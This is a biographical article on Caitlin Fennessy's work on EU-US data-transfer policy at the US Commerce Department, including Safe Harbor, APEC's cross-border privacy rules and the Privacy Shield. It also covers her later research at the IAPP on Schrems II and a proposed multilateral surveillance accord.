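# Caitlin Fennessy's career at the US Commerce Department and the IAPP

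## Education, first government posts and data-transfer policy, to 2016

Caitlin Fennessy is vice president and chief knowledge officer of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership body that trains and certifies people who work on privacy. She has held the post since October 2021, when IAPP (2021) announced her promotion from research director. Before joining the IAPP, she spent about ten years at the US Department of Commerce, working on the rules for when companies may send personal data between countries.

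Fennessy has a bachelor's in social policy from Northwestern University and a master's in public affairs from Princeton. She worked in the National Security Division of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget, and with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. IAPP (2019) and *Caitlin Fennessy*, a short biography on the national security law site Lawfare, list both posts but give no dates or duties.

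Fennessy came to privacy by accident. In 2009 she applied for a trade policy job at the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department agency that promotes US exports and deals with foreign rules that hinder them. Krysten Jenci, who hired her, advised her to go into privacy, as Fennessy recalled in March 2023 on a podcast, Red Clover Advisors' *US Privacy Regulations*. Fennessy replied that she knew nothing about it, and Jenci promised that the subject would be big and that the IAPP could teach her. Fennessy immediately began taking training courses and attending conferences. She also had to do a good deal of persuading inside the department, and remembers writing memos to political leaders on why Commerce should help small businesses move data across the Atlantic instead of helping them build websites.

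### Why a trade agency works on privacy

A US company that employs Europeans or sells to them collects information about them and usually wants to use it in the United States. If European law blocks the transfer, the company faces an obstacle to trade as real as a customs duty. Trade lawyers call such an obstacle a non-tariff barrier. In Georgetown Law's *Privacy as a Non Tariff Barrier to Trade* (2026), law professors discuss how one country's privacy protection can become a trade barrier for another.

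The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 was the law that mattered most to ITA. Fennessy explained its logic in an interview for The CyberWire's *Privacy sector shift under the Biden administration* (2021), saying that the EU began from the position that "data can't flow unless" certain conditions hold, and then set out those conditions.

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio runs payroll for its German subsidiary's 300 employees. Every month their names, salaries and bank details go from Germany to the United States, and the subsidiary needs a legal ground for sending them.

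The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, finds that a country or scheme outside the EU protects personal data well enough for data to go there freely. The United States had no general federal privacy law, and the Commission never made such a finding for the country as a whole, but it did for Safe Harbor, the first EU-US data-transfer scheme. A company joined by self-certifying, which meant publicly promising the Commerce Department that it would follow the scheme's privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission could take action if the company broke that promise. Once the Ohio parent had self-certified and included employee data in its promise, it could receive the payroll file from the EU.

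Without such a decision, the company can use standard contractual clauses, contract terms the Commission has approved for sending data abroad. The German subsidiary signs as the sender and the Ohio parent as the recipient, and the parent takes on European-style duties by contract. This requires little paperwork for one parent and one subsidiary, but a group with offices in twenty countries may have many of these agreements to keep current.

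Binding corporate rules suit the larger group better. The group writes a single set of internal data rules, binds its members to them, and asks the EU's data protection authorities (the national privacy regulators) for approval. Once they approve, the payroll data may go from Germany to Ohio or to any other group company named in the application. The rules cover only the group, so the Ohio parent needs further safeguards if it hands payroll to an outside contractor.

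Fennessy has since argued that this system is outdated. Lawmakers designed it when companies sent data from one point to another, sometimes on floppy disks, but data now moves constantly over the internet and people can reach it from anywhere.

### Defending Safe Harbor

At a panel it held on 30 September 2013, the law firm Hunton & Williams introduced Fennessy as co-administrator of Safe Harbor and ITA's leading expert on the privacy regulation that the EU was then drafting (Hunton, 2013). Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had begun to disclose the agency's surveillance programs in June, and Germany had already raised the possibility of suspending transfers under Safe Harbor.

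She told the audience that Commerce took the concerns of EU countries very seriously and stressed how much transatlantic trade depended on the scheme. She also pointed to a document ITA had issued in April clarifying that Safe Harbor applied to cloud computing. She and a colleague, Joshua Harris, were trying to get "interoperability" into the texts of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a trade agreement that the EU and the United States were negotiating. The term means, roughly, that different privacy systems are compatible enough for a company to work under several of them without starting over each time.

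### Linking the Asia-Pacific and European systems

Fennessy's work also covered Mexico, Canada and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. In Honolulu in November 2011, APEC's leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a voluntary privacy certification for companies that move data between participating economies. The United States joined on 26 July 2012 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Acting U.S. Commerce Secretary Rebecca Blank Announces U.S. Participation in APEC's Cross*, 2012).

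Fennessy was a delegate to APEC's Data Privacy Subgroup, the committee of officials that works on CBPR, and at some point its vice chair. IAPP's article on her hiring gives no dates for her term as vice chair. Harris held the post in September 2013, and Scoop's *APEC Prepares for the Digital Future of Trade* names another Commerce official, Michael Rose, as vice chair in early 2018, so Fennessy's term most likely fell between theirs. In the subgroup, she worked on CBPR, a companion scheme for processors (firms that handle data for other companies), and the attempt to align the APEC schemes with the EU's binding corporate rules.

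The two systems look much alike to a company because, under both, it writes binding internal rules for sending data across borders and an outside body must approve them first. The Article 29 Working Party's *Data Protection Authorities in the European Union and APEC Member Economies Cooperated* (2014), a press release from the joint body of EU privacy regulators, stressed this common approach.

Public regulators approve binding corporate rules, and their approval gives a company a legal ground for taking data out of the EU. CBPR policies are approved by an "accountability agent", a third-party certifier that APEC recognizes. Its certificate confirms that the company meets a baseline of privacy protection common to the region, but each economy's own laws still apply, and only companies in economies that have joined CBPR can get one. The Ohio manufacturer could not have used a CBPR certificate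 to transfer its German payroll data to the United States.

Experts from the two sides met several times between January 2013 and February 2014 to compare the requirements. The result was APEC's *Referential for Requirements for Binding Corporate Rules Submitted to National Data Protection* (2014), a checklist with 27 headings that run from data security to complaints. Under each heading, it lists what both systems require, and then what only one requires. The *Referential* rules out mutual recognition, so a company still had to go through both procedures, and some requirements were not fully compatible.

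Companies stood to save mostly staff time. A Commerce official told the IAPP in mid-2015 that industry's main complaint was the work of demonstrating a privacy program to two sets of reviewers, and that few firms had needed to change the program itself very much. IAPP's *EU and APEC officials agree to streamline BCR/CBPR application process* quotes this official without naming her, so the remarks cannot safely be attributed to Fennessy. To reduce this work, EU and APEC officials had agreed on a common questionnaire that a company could submit to both the EU regulators and its APEC accountability agent.

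Companies that had been through the process gave mixed reports. Hilary Wandall of the drug maker Merck found it much smoother for a US company to get CBPR certification first and then seek binding corporate rules. Jacobo Esquenazi, who had led Hewlett-Packard's CBPR application, considered the checklist useful for reference but no help in getting certified. Hewlett-Packard, the first company to win both approvals, pressed for the common application instead.

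Figures for the saving are scarce. Verifile, a background-screening firm, gave a secondhand account on its blog of one unnamed company whose earlier CBPR work helped cut the time for its binding corporate rules to nine months. Few companies were in a position to benefit. In mid-2015, 69 had binding corporate rules and 12 had CBPR certification, and only four economies took part in CBPR.

The effort then lost momentum. APEC officials met a representative of the European Commission in Vietnam in August 2017 to revive it. They resumed roughly where the earlier group had stopped three years before, with the checklist complete and only first steps made toward easier dual certification, according to Hunton's *APEC, EU Discuss Interoperability Data Transfer Mechanisms* (2017). Fennessy led ITA's share of this work, according to The Knowledge Group's *Caitlin Fennessy, Senior Policy Advisor, Data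 Flows and Privacy Team, U.S. International* (2017), a promotional notice for a webcast on which she was due to speak. The IAPP credits her only with trying to align the systems.

### The fall of Safe Harbor

Meanwhile, the European side of her work had become urgent. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where Snowden's disclosures suggested that intelligence agencies could access it. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which struck down the Safe Harbor adequacy decision on 6 October 2015.

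The judges faulted the Commission for approving the scheme without finding that US law in fact ensured protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. They did not examine the content of the privacy principles that companies had promised to follow, but they observed that US national security requirements took priority over those principles when they conflicted. They held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A company could therefore have kept every promise it made to the Commerce Department and still have immediately lost its legal basis for transfers.

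The decision upset people who had built the scheme. In IAPP's *Thought for the week* (2026), a former Commerce official who spent three years negotiating Safe Harbor in the late 1990s recalls telling an audience that Schrems had "killed my baby".

The Ohio manufacturer would now have needed standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules. On 6 November the Commission published guidance on the transfer methods that were still available. On 2 February 2016 the EU and the US reached a political agreement on a replacement, the EU-US Privacy Shield, as the European Commission (2016) reported later that month. The Commission adopted it in July.

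### Her part in the negotiation

Fennessy was on the Commerce Department's negotiating team from 2014 through 2016, according to The Knowledge Group. In 2014, Safe Harbor was still in force and the two governments were already discussing how to fix it. After the judgment, they had to replace it.

Fennessy was one member of a team that included more senior officials. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Justin Antonipillai, Counselor, Delegated Duties of Under Secretary for Economic Affairs* names Antonipillai as co-leader of the US negotiators. A former law-firm partner who had joined the department in 2013, he led the dialogues with the Commission, briefed congressional committees and EU member states, and testified before the European Parliament. IAPP's *Ted Dean* describes Dean, who ran the department's work on service industries, as the leader of the earlier Safe Harbor consultations with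 the Commission. *Shannon Coe*, a biography from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, calls Coe, another ITA official, a key member of the negotiating team.

In the 2023 podcast, Fennessy said she was the "career staff lead" during the talks. Career staff are permanent civil servants, not political appointees, so her description is compatible with Antonipillai's leading role. She was recalling the talks seven years later, and neither the Commerce Department's biography of Antonipillai nor the 2017 webcast notice attributes any particular clause or concession to her.

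A Commerce records officer apologized for a delay in answering a journalist's public-records request, MuckRock's *U.S. Safe Harbor negotiating team communications about NSA surveillance*. He said that the experts who had to review the documents, whom he did not name, were also negotiating the Privacy Shield and were about to leave for another two-week round in Brussels.

### Teaching, and a seat at the IAPP

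Fennessy also taught international privacy policy as an adjunct professor, at the University of New Hampshire School of Law in 2014 and at the University of Maine School of Law in 2015 and 2016. The Maine appointment overlapped with the most intense period of the negotiation.

Meanwhile, Fennessy, who had trained with the IAPP, became more involved in it. She earned its certification in US privacy law, and by early 2019 she had spoken at its conferences and web conferences more than a dozen times. The Knowledge Group's notice of March 2017, when she was still a government official, also lists her as a member of the IAPP's Research Advisory Board. The IAPP's announcements of her hiring do not mention the seat, so that notice is the only source for the claim.

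## Running the Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2019

The Commerce Department began accepting companies into the Privacy Shield on 1 August 2016. Companies certified their own compliance, as they had under Safe Harbor, but the department promised the European Commission closer checks and said it had doubled the program's staff. Fennessy worked on the Privacy Shield for the next two and a half years, first as Commerce's liaison to the EU's data protection authorities and later as director.

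### How a company joined

The Ohio manufacturer that wanted its German subsidiary's payroll file had to start with its privacy policy. The International Trade Administration's *Privacy Shield Framework* (2016), the official text of the scheme, lists 13 things a company had to tell people, including what data it collected and why, which outside parties received it, how people could see their own records and where they could complain. The company also had to disclose that public authorities could require it to hand over data, including for national security.

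The company then had to follow the policy. People could refuse to let it pass their data to outsiders or use the data for a materially different purpose. For sensitive information, such as health or union membership, the company generally needed their express consent to do either. If it hired a contractor to run payroll, it had to require the contractor to provide the same level of protection, and it remained liable for the contractor's violations unless it could prove it was not responsible.

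The next step was to register with an independent body that would handle people's complaints for free. The company could choose a private dispute-resolution service for customer data, but if it brought in data about employees, such as payroll data, it had to cooperate with the European data protection authorities and follow their advice.

The company then self-certified by sending Commerce a form that described the data and what it would do with them. Commerce staff compared the form with the privacy policy and asked for clarification if the two conflicted. Once satisfied, they added the company to a public list, and from that day the German subsidiary could send the payroll file.

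At first, a company's privacy policy had to state that it followed the Privacy Shield principles before Commerce had approved the company. The Commission objected that applicants were announcing their membership too early. From February 2018, the company published its policy only after Commerce had finished its review, and Commerce then added the company to the list.

Companies had to recertify every year. A company that applied to recertify but did not finish within 45 days went onto an inactive list and could no longer receive data under the scheme. A company that left still had duties, because it held data that Europeans had entrusted to it under the principles. Of the 38 companies that had withdrawn by August 2018, 17 chose to return or delete the data, 12 kept it and continued to apply the principles, and nine promised to protect it in another approved way.

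### Who enforced the promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could again act against companies that broke their promises, and the Department of Transportation could do the same for airlines and ticket agents. Someone who had tried every other remedy could take a company to binding arbitration. The arbitrators could order it to correct or delete that person's data but could not award damages.

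The Privacy Shield principles did not restrain the intelligence agencies because, as in Safe Harbor, they gave way where national security required it. The State Department therefore created a separate official, the Privacy Shield ombudsperson, to look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Sullivan (2020), in *Testimony of James M. Sullivan*, told a Senate committee that the ombudsperson also covered data sent under standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules. The office therefore mattered even to companies that had never joined the Privacy Shield.

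### Liaison to the European authorities

According to The Knowledge Group, Fennessy became the liaison after the Commission adopted the scheme. Commerce had promised to create the post as part of the agreement. If a German authority believed the Ohio manufacturer was breaking the principles, it could send the case to the liaison on a standard form. Commerce would try to settle the matter with the company and report back within 90 days. The liaison also received tips about companies that falsely claimed to be members, and answered the authorities' questions about particular companies and rules.

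By October 2018, no authority had made a formal referral through this channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018) on the scheme's second year. One authority had informally pointed out that a company's contact details were missing, and Commerce had put it in touch with the company.

In August 2018, Commerce and the authorities published joint guidance on what a member must do before passing data to someone else and how the principles apply to a firm that only processes data for a customer. Companies had found both questions confusing, and several told the Commission that the guidance helped.

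Commerce and the European authorities could not agree on what counted as human resources data. If a German subsidiary sent its payroll to an unrelated American payroll firm instead of to its parent in Ohio, Commerce regarded the file as ordinary customer data, because the people in it did not work for the American firm. The European authorities held that data collected in an employment relationship remained human resources data no matter who received it, and should keep the additional safeguards. After two years, they had agreed only to continue discussing the question.

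Fennessy may have left the liaison post before much of this happened. The latest evidence that she held it is the Knowledge Group's notice from March 2017.

### What she told companies

In April 2017, Fennessy spoke at an IAPP conference with Hugh Stevenson of the FTC and Bruno Gencarelli of the European Commission. Their shared slides do not show who wrote which part, but those on Commerce's work and on company compliance are most likely hers, since she was the only speaker from Commerce.

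About 2,000 organizations certified in the first nine months. Fennessy, Stevenson and Gencarelli warned applicants in *Getting Privacy Shield Right* that Commerce would not finalize a certification until the privacy policy covered all 13 required elements. A company had 45 days to respond to a complaint from someone in the EU and had to designate a contact person.

Other advice covered easy mistakes, such as leaving Safe Harbor but keeping old references to it in company policies, which could amount to a false claim. The advice on how long to keep data was simply "Have a plan!" Contracts with outside recipients had to guarantee the same level of protection, but Commerce prescribed no wording.

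ITA was still looking for an organization to run the arbitration, and had yet to issue the questionnaires it would use to check compliance and to follow up with companies that left. With Safe Harbor gone, companies had good reason to ask how the framework was designed to last. One slide covered that question, and listed the EU's coming privacy law, the European Court of Justice and the annual review as the points to discuss.

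### When she became director

When IAPP announced in February 2019 that it had hired Fennessy, it described her as the current director of the Privacy Shield program. Neither the announcement nor her later IAPP biography, *Caitlin Fennessy, CIPP/US*, gives a starting date for that role. She was still a senior policy advisor in April 2017, so she became director at some point in the next 22 months.

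Fennessy probably became director in the later part of that period. Ross recalled in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross at the Second Annual Review* that Commerce set up a separate Privacy Shield office during the program's first year. But Shannon Coe, Fennessy's colleague on the negotiating team, led the program's implementation and oversaw the first annual review in Washington in September 2017, according to Coe's biography on the website of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. If Coe was running the program then, Fennessy became director after that review. The biography does not give Coe's title at the time, however, and their roles may have overlapped.

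Sullivan, a deputy assistant secretary senior to the director, oversaw the Privacy Shield team and led the American side of the annual reviews with it from July 2017. IAPP's *Alex Greenstein*, a biography of Fennessy's successor, describes the director's job as managing the program and handling policy on transatlantic privacy, data flows and digital trade.

### The second annual review

The Commission had to review every year whether the Privacy Shield protected Europeans' data well enough. In its first review, in 2017, it found that the Americans had set up the necessary structures but had concentrated on certifying companies and done little to check on them afterwards. For example, Commerce had questionnaires for investigating companies but had not used them. The Commission made ten recommendations, and officials met in Brussels on 18 and 19 October 2018 to assess what had been done about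 them.

By then 3,858 companies had certified, while Safe Harbor had taken 13 years to reach just over 4,000. More than 1,000 applications were waiting for review, and in August the International Trade Administration had asked companies for patience during the "surge" in its *EU-U.S. and Swiss-U.S. Privacy Shield Program Update* (2018). The surge coincided with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the EU's 1995 directive in May 2018 and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Adequacy decisions made under the old directive remained in force.

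About 60 percent of members were small or medium-sized businesses, according to Ross, and more than 1,000 members used the scheme for employee data. Sullivan later argued that many small firms could not afford the alternatives. He was defending a program he had run, but his argument fits the fact that 93 percent of companies recertified.

The department had also started looking for problems on its own initiative. In January 2018 it told the Commission about random spot checks, in which staff tested whether a company's contact person replied, whether its privacy policy was online and still met the requirements, and whether its complaint body was available. Commerce had checked 100 companies by October and found problems at 21. Some contacts never answered, some policies were no longer online and others lacked required information. All 21 companies fixed the problems after Commerce sent them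 a questionnaire.

A failure rate of 21 percent is high for such basic requirements. If those 100 companies were typical, around 800 of the 3,858 members had a similar undetected flaw. The checks also revealed little about how companies treated personal data, since a company could answer its email and post a compliant policy while misusing the data it received.

Commerce had sent over 400 warning letters since the program began, to companies that seemed to be breaking the rules or falsely claiming membership. Most resolved the matter within 30 days. The department referred 56 companies to the FTC between the first and second reviews, and five of those referrals led to enforcement. Many referrals concerned matters such as unpaid fees, and most companies fixed the problem after being referred, which helps explain the small number.

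The department as a whole achieved these results. Fennessy may have been director for only part of the period, and many of the improvements responded to recommendations the Commission made in 2017.

The FTC had brought eight Privacy Shield cases in all, each against a company that falsely said it was a member. Three of them dated from 2017, and Hunton Privacy Blog's *U.S. Department of Commerce Posts Update of Actions* (2018) also describes those three as false-claims actions. In two of the eight cases, the FTC also alleged that the company had failed to confirm that it would keep protecting data after leaving the program. The agency told the Commission that it had begun demanding documents from members to look for deeper violations, but it would give few details, which the Commission called "very regrettable".

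### The critics and the Commission's answer

The Cambridge Analytica scandal had made enforcement more pressing. In March 2018 a former employee revealed that the political consulting firm had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent. Cambridge Analytica was a certified member of the Privacy Shield and stayed on the list until its certification lapsed in June. The FTC was investigating whether Facebook had broken its Privacy Shield promises, and Commerce said it would remove Facebook from the list if the FTC found that it had.

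On 5 July 2018, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling on the Commission to suspend the scheme unless the United States complied fully by 1 September. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which let the deadline pass but treated the Parliament's views as an important contribution to its October review.

The lack of a permanent ombudsperson was a more obvious failing. The role belonged to an under secretary of state, a job that still had no permanent holder two years after the scheme began. On 28 September 2018, three weeks before the review, President Trump named Manisha Singh, an assistant secretary, as acting under secretary. Ross told the Europeans that her appointment showed how seriously Washington took the role and that the complaints system was "fully operational". Yet in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Press Statement from Commissioner Věra Jourová and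 Secretary of Commerce*, he and Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, also acknowledged the need for "prompt progress" on a permanent nominee.

The Senate had filled other vacancies shortly before the meeting, confirming three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Until then, the board had lacked enough members to function normally. The Commission had also hoped that Congress would write into law the privacy protections for foreigners contained in a presidential directive on surveillance. Congress renewed the main surveillance law in January 2018 without adding them, so they still depended on a directive that a president could withdraw.

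In December 2018, the Commission concluded that the Privacy Shield still adequately protected Europeans' data. Its staff welcomed Commerce's new checks but said they could not yet fully assess whether the checks worked, partly because there were so few complaints. The independent complaint bodies had received only 38 eligible complaints in a year, Commerce had received none from individuals, and nobody had asked for arbitration.

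The staff thought the numbers were low because companies generally resolved people's requests before they became formal complaints. That may be right, but many people also seem to have misunderstood the system. The Better Business Bureau, one of the complaint bodies, received 525 complaints and found none eligible, mostly because they concerned companies that had chosen another body or had never joined the scheme.

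In January 2019, the European data protection authorities issued an opinion that also found improvements but raised concerns, according to *Two Developments For Privacy Shield Program For EU-US Data Transfers* (2019), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA. The previous week, the White House had announced that it would nominate Keith Krach, former head of the electronic-signature company DocuSign, as under secretary. If the Senate confirmed him, he would be the first permanent ombudsperson (IAPP, 2019). Jourová welcomed the choice and urged the Senate to hold its hearings quickly.

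### Her departure and successor

Fennessy left government to join the IAPP in March 2019. Alex Greenstein became director of the Privacy Shield that July. He came from the State Department, as Merken reported for Bloomberg Law, and had overseen the scheme's negotiation from the White House's National Security Council in 2015 and 2016.

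## Senior fellow and research director at the IAPP, 2019 to 2021

On 4 February 2019 the IAPP announced that Fennessy would take the new post of senior privacy fellow. The association wanted her to strengthen and help lead its group of journalists and researchers, who explain new laws to members. Its reporters already often used her as a source. According to the IAPP, she would create practical tools for privacy staff, including on international transfers, and track the many rules and voluntary schemes that affect their work. She started in early March.

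### Privacy engineering

One of her first assignments at the IAPP was to lead its work on privacy engineering, which meant defining the field, explaining why it mattered and finding ways to support the people in it. In a 2019 IAPP article, she called it the technical side of the privacy profession. Privacy engineers make sure that a product's design follows the privacy rules that lawyers write. Some practitioners told her the job was mostly managing a process, others said it was mostly technical skill, and she thought both were right.

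Her article cites the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook. One of the FTC's complaints was that Facebook had deceptively reused personal information people had provided for authentication. A lawyer can write a policy against such reuse, but someone also has to build the company's systems to follow it.

Fennessy argued that companies now had little choice. The GDPR requires them to build data protection into their products, and regulators in France, Ireland and elsewhere were investing in their own technical expertise. Many companies had also complied with the GDPR through manual procedures that could not keep up. More than 200 vendors offered privacy technology products, and buyers needed some technical knowledge to tell which would help.

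She also reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had asked the IAPP whether privacy staff were equipped to use its forthcoming privacy framework. The IAPP compared the framework with the syllabus for its privacy management certificate and found that they matched closely. This is only modest evidence that staff were equipped, because the IAPP sells the certificate and a syllabus shows what people study for an exam, not what they can do at work.

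### Research director

The IAPP still called Fennessy senior privacy fellow when that article was published. She had become research director by 22 July 2020, when the IAPP used the new title in *The Schrems II Decision* (2020), a page about an online discussion. She kept the engineering work and also served as the association's in-house privacy expert, according to a speaker biography from her time as research director on the events site of ISC2, a membership body for cybersecurity professionals.

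Fennessy's work covered far more than data transfers. In 2020 and 2021 she wrote about contact tracing and online court hearings during the pandemic, California's new privacy law, ransomware, and Google's and Apple's changes to online advertising. She also explained Brazil's data transfer rules and interviewed Joe Jones about the United Kingdom's plans for its own. After her promotion in October 2021, the IAPP hired Mark Thompson as director of research and insights and Katharina Koerner as senior fellow of privacy engineering (IAPP, 2022).

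### The Schrems II ruling

On 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the adequacy decision for the Privacy Shield, the program Fennessy had directed until the previous year. More than 5,000 companies relied on the program. The case arose from Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook, and lawyers call the judgment Schrems II.

Fennessy explained the ruling to privacy staff in *The 'Schrems II' decision*, an article she wrote soon afterwards. The first of the court's two main reasons was that US surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and proportionate, as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. The judges looked at Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel companies to provide data, and Executive Order 12333, which sets out the agencies' general powers to gather intelligence. They held that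 neither met the EU's minimum safeguards, even when read together with the presidential directive that protected foreigners.

Second, Europeans had no effective remedy. They could not enforce rights against the US authorities in court, and the Privacy Shield ombudsperson did not make up for this. The adequacy decision did not indicate that the ombudsperson could bind the intelligence agencies, and it gave the ombudsperson no particular protection against dismissal. The court objected to the design of the office, so a permanent appointment would not have resolved the objection.

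The court upheld standard contractual clauses but made them much harder to use. A company must check, case by case, whether the law of the destination country protects the data adequately. If it does not, the company must add safeguards or suspend the transfer. If the company does neither, the data protection authority must step in. A recipient that cannot comply with the clauses must return or destroy the data it has already received.

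Fennessy suggested a check in which the Ohio manufacturer and its German subsidiary would first ask whether the surveillance laws apply to the payroll file. If they do, the companies would then ask whether those laws contain proportionate limits and effective remedies in that context. Since the court had just found US protections lacking, a company would struggle to answer yes. It could instead change the transfer, and Fennessy mentioned encryption as a possibility. Encryption gives a payroll file only limited protection, because the parent company has to read the names and bank details to pay people, and the government can demand a readable copy from anyone who has one.

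She advised Privacy Shield members to find another legal basis and reminded them that the FTC could still enforce the promises they had already made. Binding corporate rules were an option, but she presumed they faced similar limits, even though the court had not discussed them. Companies could also consider consent and the other exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR, and she told them to study the regulators' guidance on how narrow those exceptions are.

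Schrems's privacy group, noyb, read the exceptions more generously. Its first statement on the ruling, *CJEU Judgment* (2020), called them a solid basis for most legal transactions with the United States. noyb was stricter about the clauses, insisting that Facebook and other companies subject to US surveillance law could no longer use them. Fennessy left that question to case-by-case assessment, and her article did not defend the program she had run or criticize the judges.

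### Two discussions with Schrems

The day after the ruling, Fennessy moderated an online discussion between Schrems and Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells. According to the IAPP, Schrems said the court had addressed essentially all of noyb's concerns. He said his side had linked its arguments so that the clauses could be valid only if the authorities had a duty to act when companies broke them.

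Ustaran thought the survival of the clauses was perhaps the most important result, but said they had been almost too good to be true, because a company could sign them and forget about them. Now it had to find out whether it could keep the promises in them.

In a discussion of how to avoid a "Schrems III", Schrems said no new deal would be possible unless the EU changed its Charter or the United States changed Section 702. He hoped American industry would press Washington to change Section 702. Ustaran also expected the solution to be legislation.

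The three met again in July 2021. Ustaran said companies could use contracts and technology as an interim measure while governments worked on a lasting solution. According to the IAPP, Schrems saw a "clash of jurisdictions" that paperwork could not fix and suggested that keeping data in Europe might be the easiest answer, although that was not his goal.

### The case for a surveillance accord

In *A Multilateral Surveillance Accord*, an essay published on Lawfare on 23 April 2021, Fennessy argued that democracies should negotiate common rules on surveillance and gave three reasons for acting soon.

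Her first reason was that the court had given companies the impossible task of protecting data against foreign governments, which they cannot control. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU privacy regulators, had suggested in draft guidance that encryption might be the only safe option, while acknowledging that it often makes the data useless to the recipient. Storing the data in Europe seemed to be the remaining option. But France's highest administrative court had then examined whether a foreign government could obtain data held by a company's subsidiary in the EU, which implied that even European storage might not be enough.

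She also considered adequacy decisions one-sided. Since the GDPR, the Commission has had to examine a foreign country's national security surveillance before approving data transfers there. It can demand reforms from the United States that it has no power to demand from France, because EU members largely control their own national security. Foreign governments are reluctant to accept limits that do not bind EU members.

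Finally, countries around the world were copying the EU's transfer restrictions into their own privacy laws. Most had not yet blocked transfers because of another country's surveillance, but Fennessy thought they eventually would.

#### Where to start

An accord could cover two kinds of surveillance. In compelled access, a government orders a company to hand over data. In direct access, an agency obtains the data itself, for example by intercepting communications or hacking, usually without the company's knowledge. The court had criticized the American rules on both, and Fennessy thought both deserved attention.

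To make quick progress, however, she suggested starting where intelligence work meets commercial business. The conflict is plain there because companies have to obey the laws of several countries at once. European governments also had a reason to negotiate, because in October 2020 the EU's court had ruled that EU law applies to their security agencies when those agencies deal directly with commercial operators. Fennessy noted that the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, had already begun work on principles for government access to company-held data.

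Fennessy wanted intelligence and law enforcement officials in the talks because they know which limits their agencies can accept. Until then, they had mostly left the debate to trade and privacy officials, a group that had once included her.

#### What three existing agreements offer

General treaties were little help as models, since they usually exempt national security. Fennessy turned instead to three agreements on law enforcement:

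- The Umbrella Agreement covers personal information that EU and US authorities share to prevent and prosecute crime. It binds both sides to necessity and proportionality, as each applies those principles in its own law, and provides for independent oversight and for redress in court.
- The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Agreement lets the US government obtain data on international payments stored in the EU when it is investigating terrorism. Its privacy protections apply regardless of nationality or residence.
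- The UK-US agreement under the CLOUD Act, an American law on cross-border access to data, covers orders for evidence of serious crime. Each order must concern a specific person or identifier, such as an account, and is subject to independent review.

She identified six features of these agreements that an accord could copy. The agreements contain widely recognized privacy principles, and they restrict exceptions to those principles in a way she considered well aligned with the EU court's case law. They set common standards but let each country interpret them. They also accommodate different legal systems, bind both sides, and allow data to flow.

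Much of her argument depends on letting each country interpret the standards. In the terrorist finance agreement, for example, "proportionality" refers for the United States to the Constitution's requirement of reasonableness and to bans on overbroad orders and arbitrary official action, while for the EU it rests on the European Convention on Human Rights and on EU and national law. Fennessy saw this as a way to agree on a politically difficult word without either side adopting the other's case law.

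### Would the EU's court accept it?

On the day of the ruling, Schrems had rejected any bargain over the standard itself, saying that the EU would not change its fundamental rights "to please the NSA". A year after Fennessy's essay, his group, noyb, developed the point in *Announcement of a New EU-US Personal Data Transfer Framework* (2022), an open letter to officials on both sides. The letter concerned a new deal between Brussels and Washington and did not discuss Fennessy's proposal, but its argument applies directly to her proposal.

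noyb's argument was that shared words achieve nothing if the two sides mean different things by them. The US directive that the court examined in Schrems II had already promised surveillance "as tailored as feasible", and the Commission had treated this as equivalent to proportionality. The court disagreed. Now the United States planned to write "necessary and proportionate" into an executive order while continuing the same programs. If it used those words as the court does, noyb reasoned, it would have to stop or severely limit the programs. Schrems predicted that the court's definition would prevail in the end, as ASIS International (2023), a security professionals' association, quoted him. On this view, European governments could sign Fennessy's accord and still see the court block transfers.

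Her essay contains a partial reply. The EU had already accepted agreements with the United States that left each side to interpret shared principles. An accord would also bind European governments, whose surveillance the court had begun to examine, so Europe would not necessarily be simply lowering its standard for the Americans.

This answers the political part of the objection better than the legal part. Reciprocal duties would give Washington a reason to negotiate that an adequacy decision does not. The three agreements show what governments will sign, but Fennessy cites no judgment in which the EU's court upheld any of them. Police requests are also an easier case, because an order under the UK-US agreement has to name a target, whereas noyb's complaint was about bulk surveillance. Fennessy acknowledged that protections would be harder to establish for intelligence work.

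Three months after Fennessy's essay, Schrems said in *Statement by Max Schrems on the "Schrems II" Anniversary* (2021) that the only long-term solution was some form of "no spy" agreement among democracies, possibly within a decade. It would protect people's privacy wherever they lived and whatever their citizenship. Fennessy wanted to get past "no-spy treaty rhetoric", but she too listed nondiscrimination among the protections worth copying. They differed most over whether each country could decide for itself what the common standard required.

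### The OECD declaration

The OECD's members had begun their talks in December 2020, four months before Fennessy's essay, according to Christakis, Propp and Swire's *Towards OECD Principles for Government Access to Data* (2021). The members soon disagreed over the choice she had described. The United States and several allies wanted to finish principles on compelled access first, while the European Commission and others wanted to cover direct access as well. The dispute stopped the work in July 2021, and members agreed that December to resume it.

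A year later, on 14 December 2022, the OECD's 38 member countries and the EU adopted the *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities*. Its seven principles require a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, careful handling of data, transparency, oversight and redress. Countries interpret the principles under their own laws, much as Fennessy had proposed, and the drafters included security and law enforcement experts. There is no evidence that her essay influenced the declaration, and the similarities may reflect ideas already under discussion.

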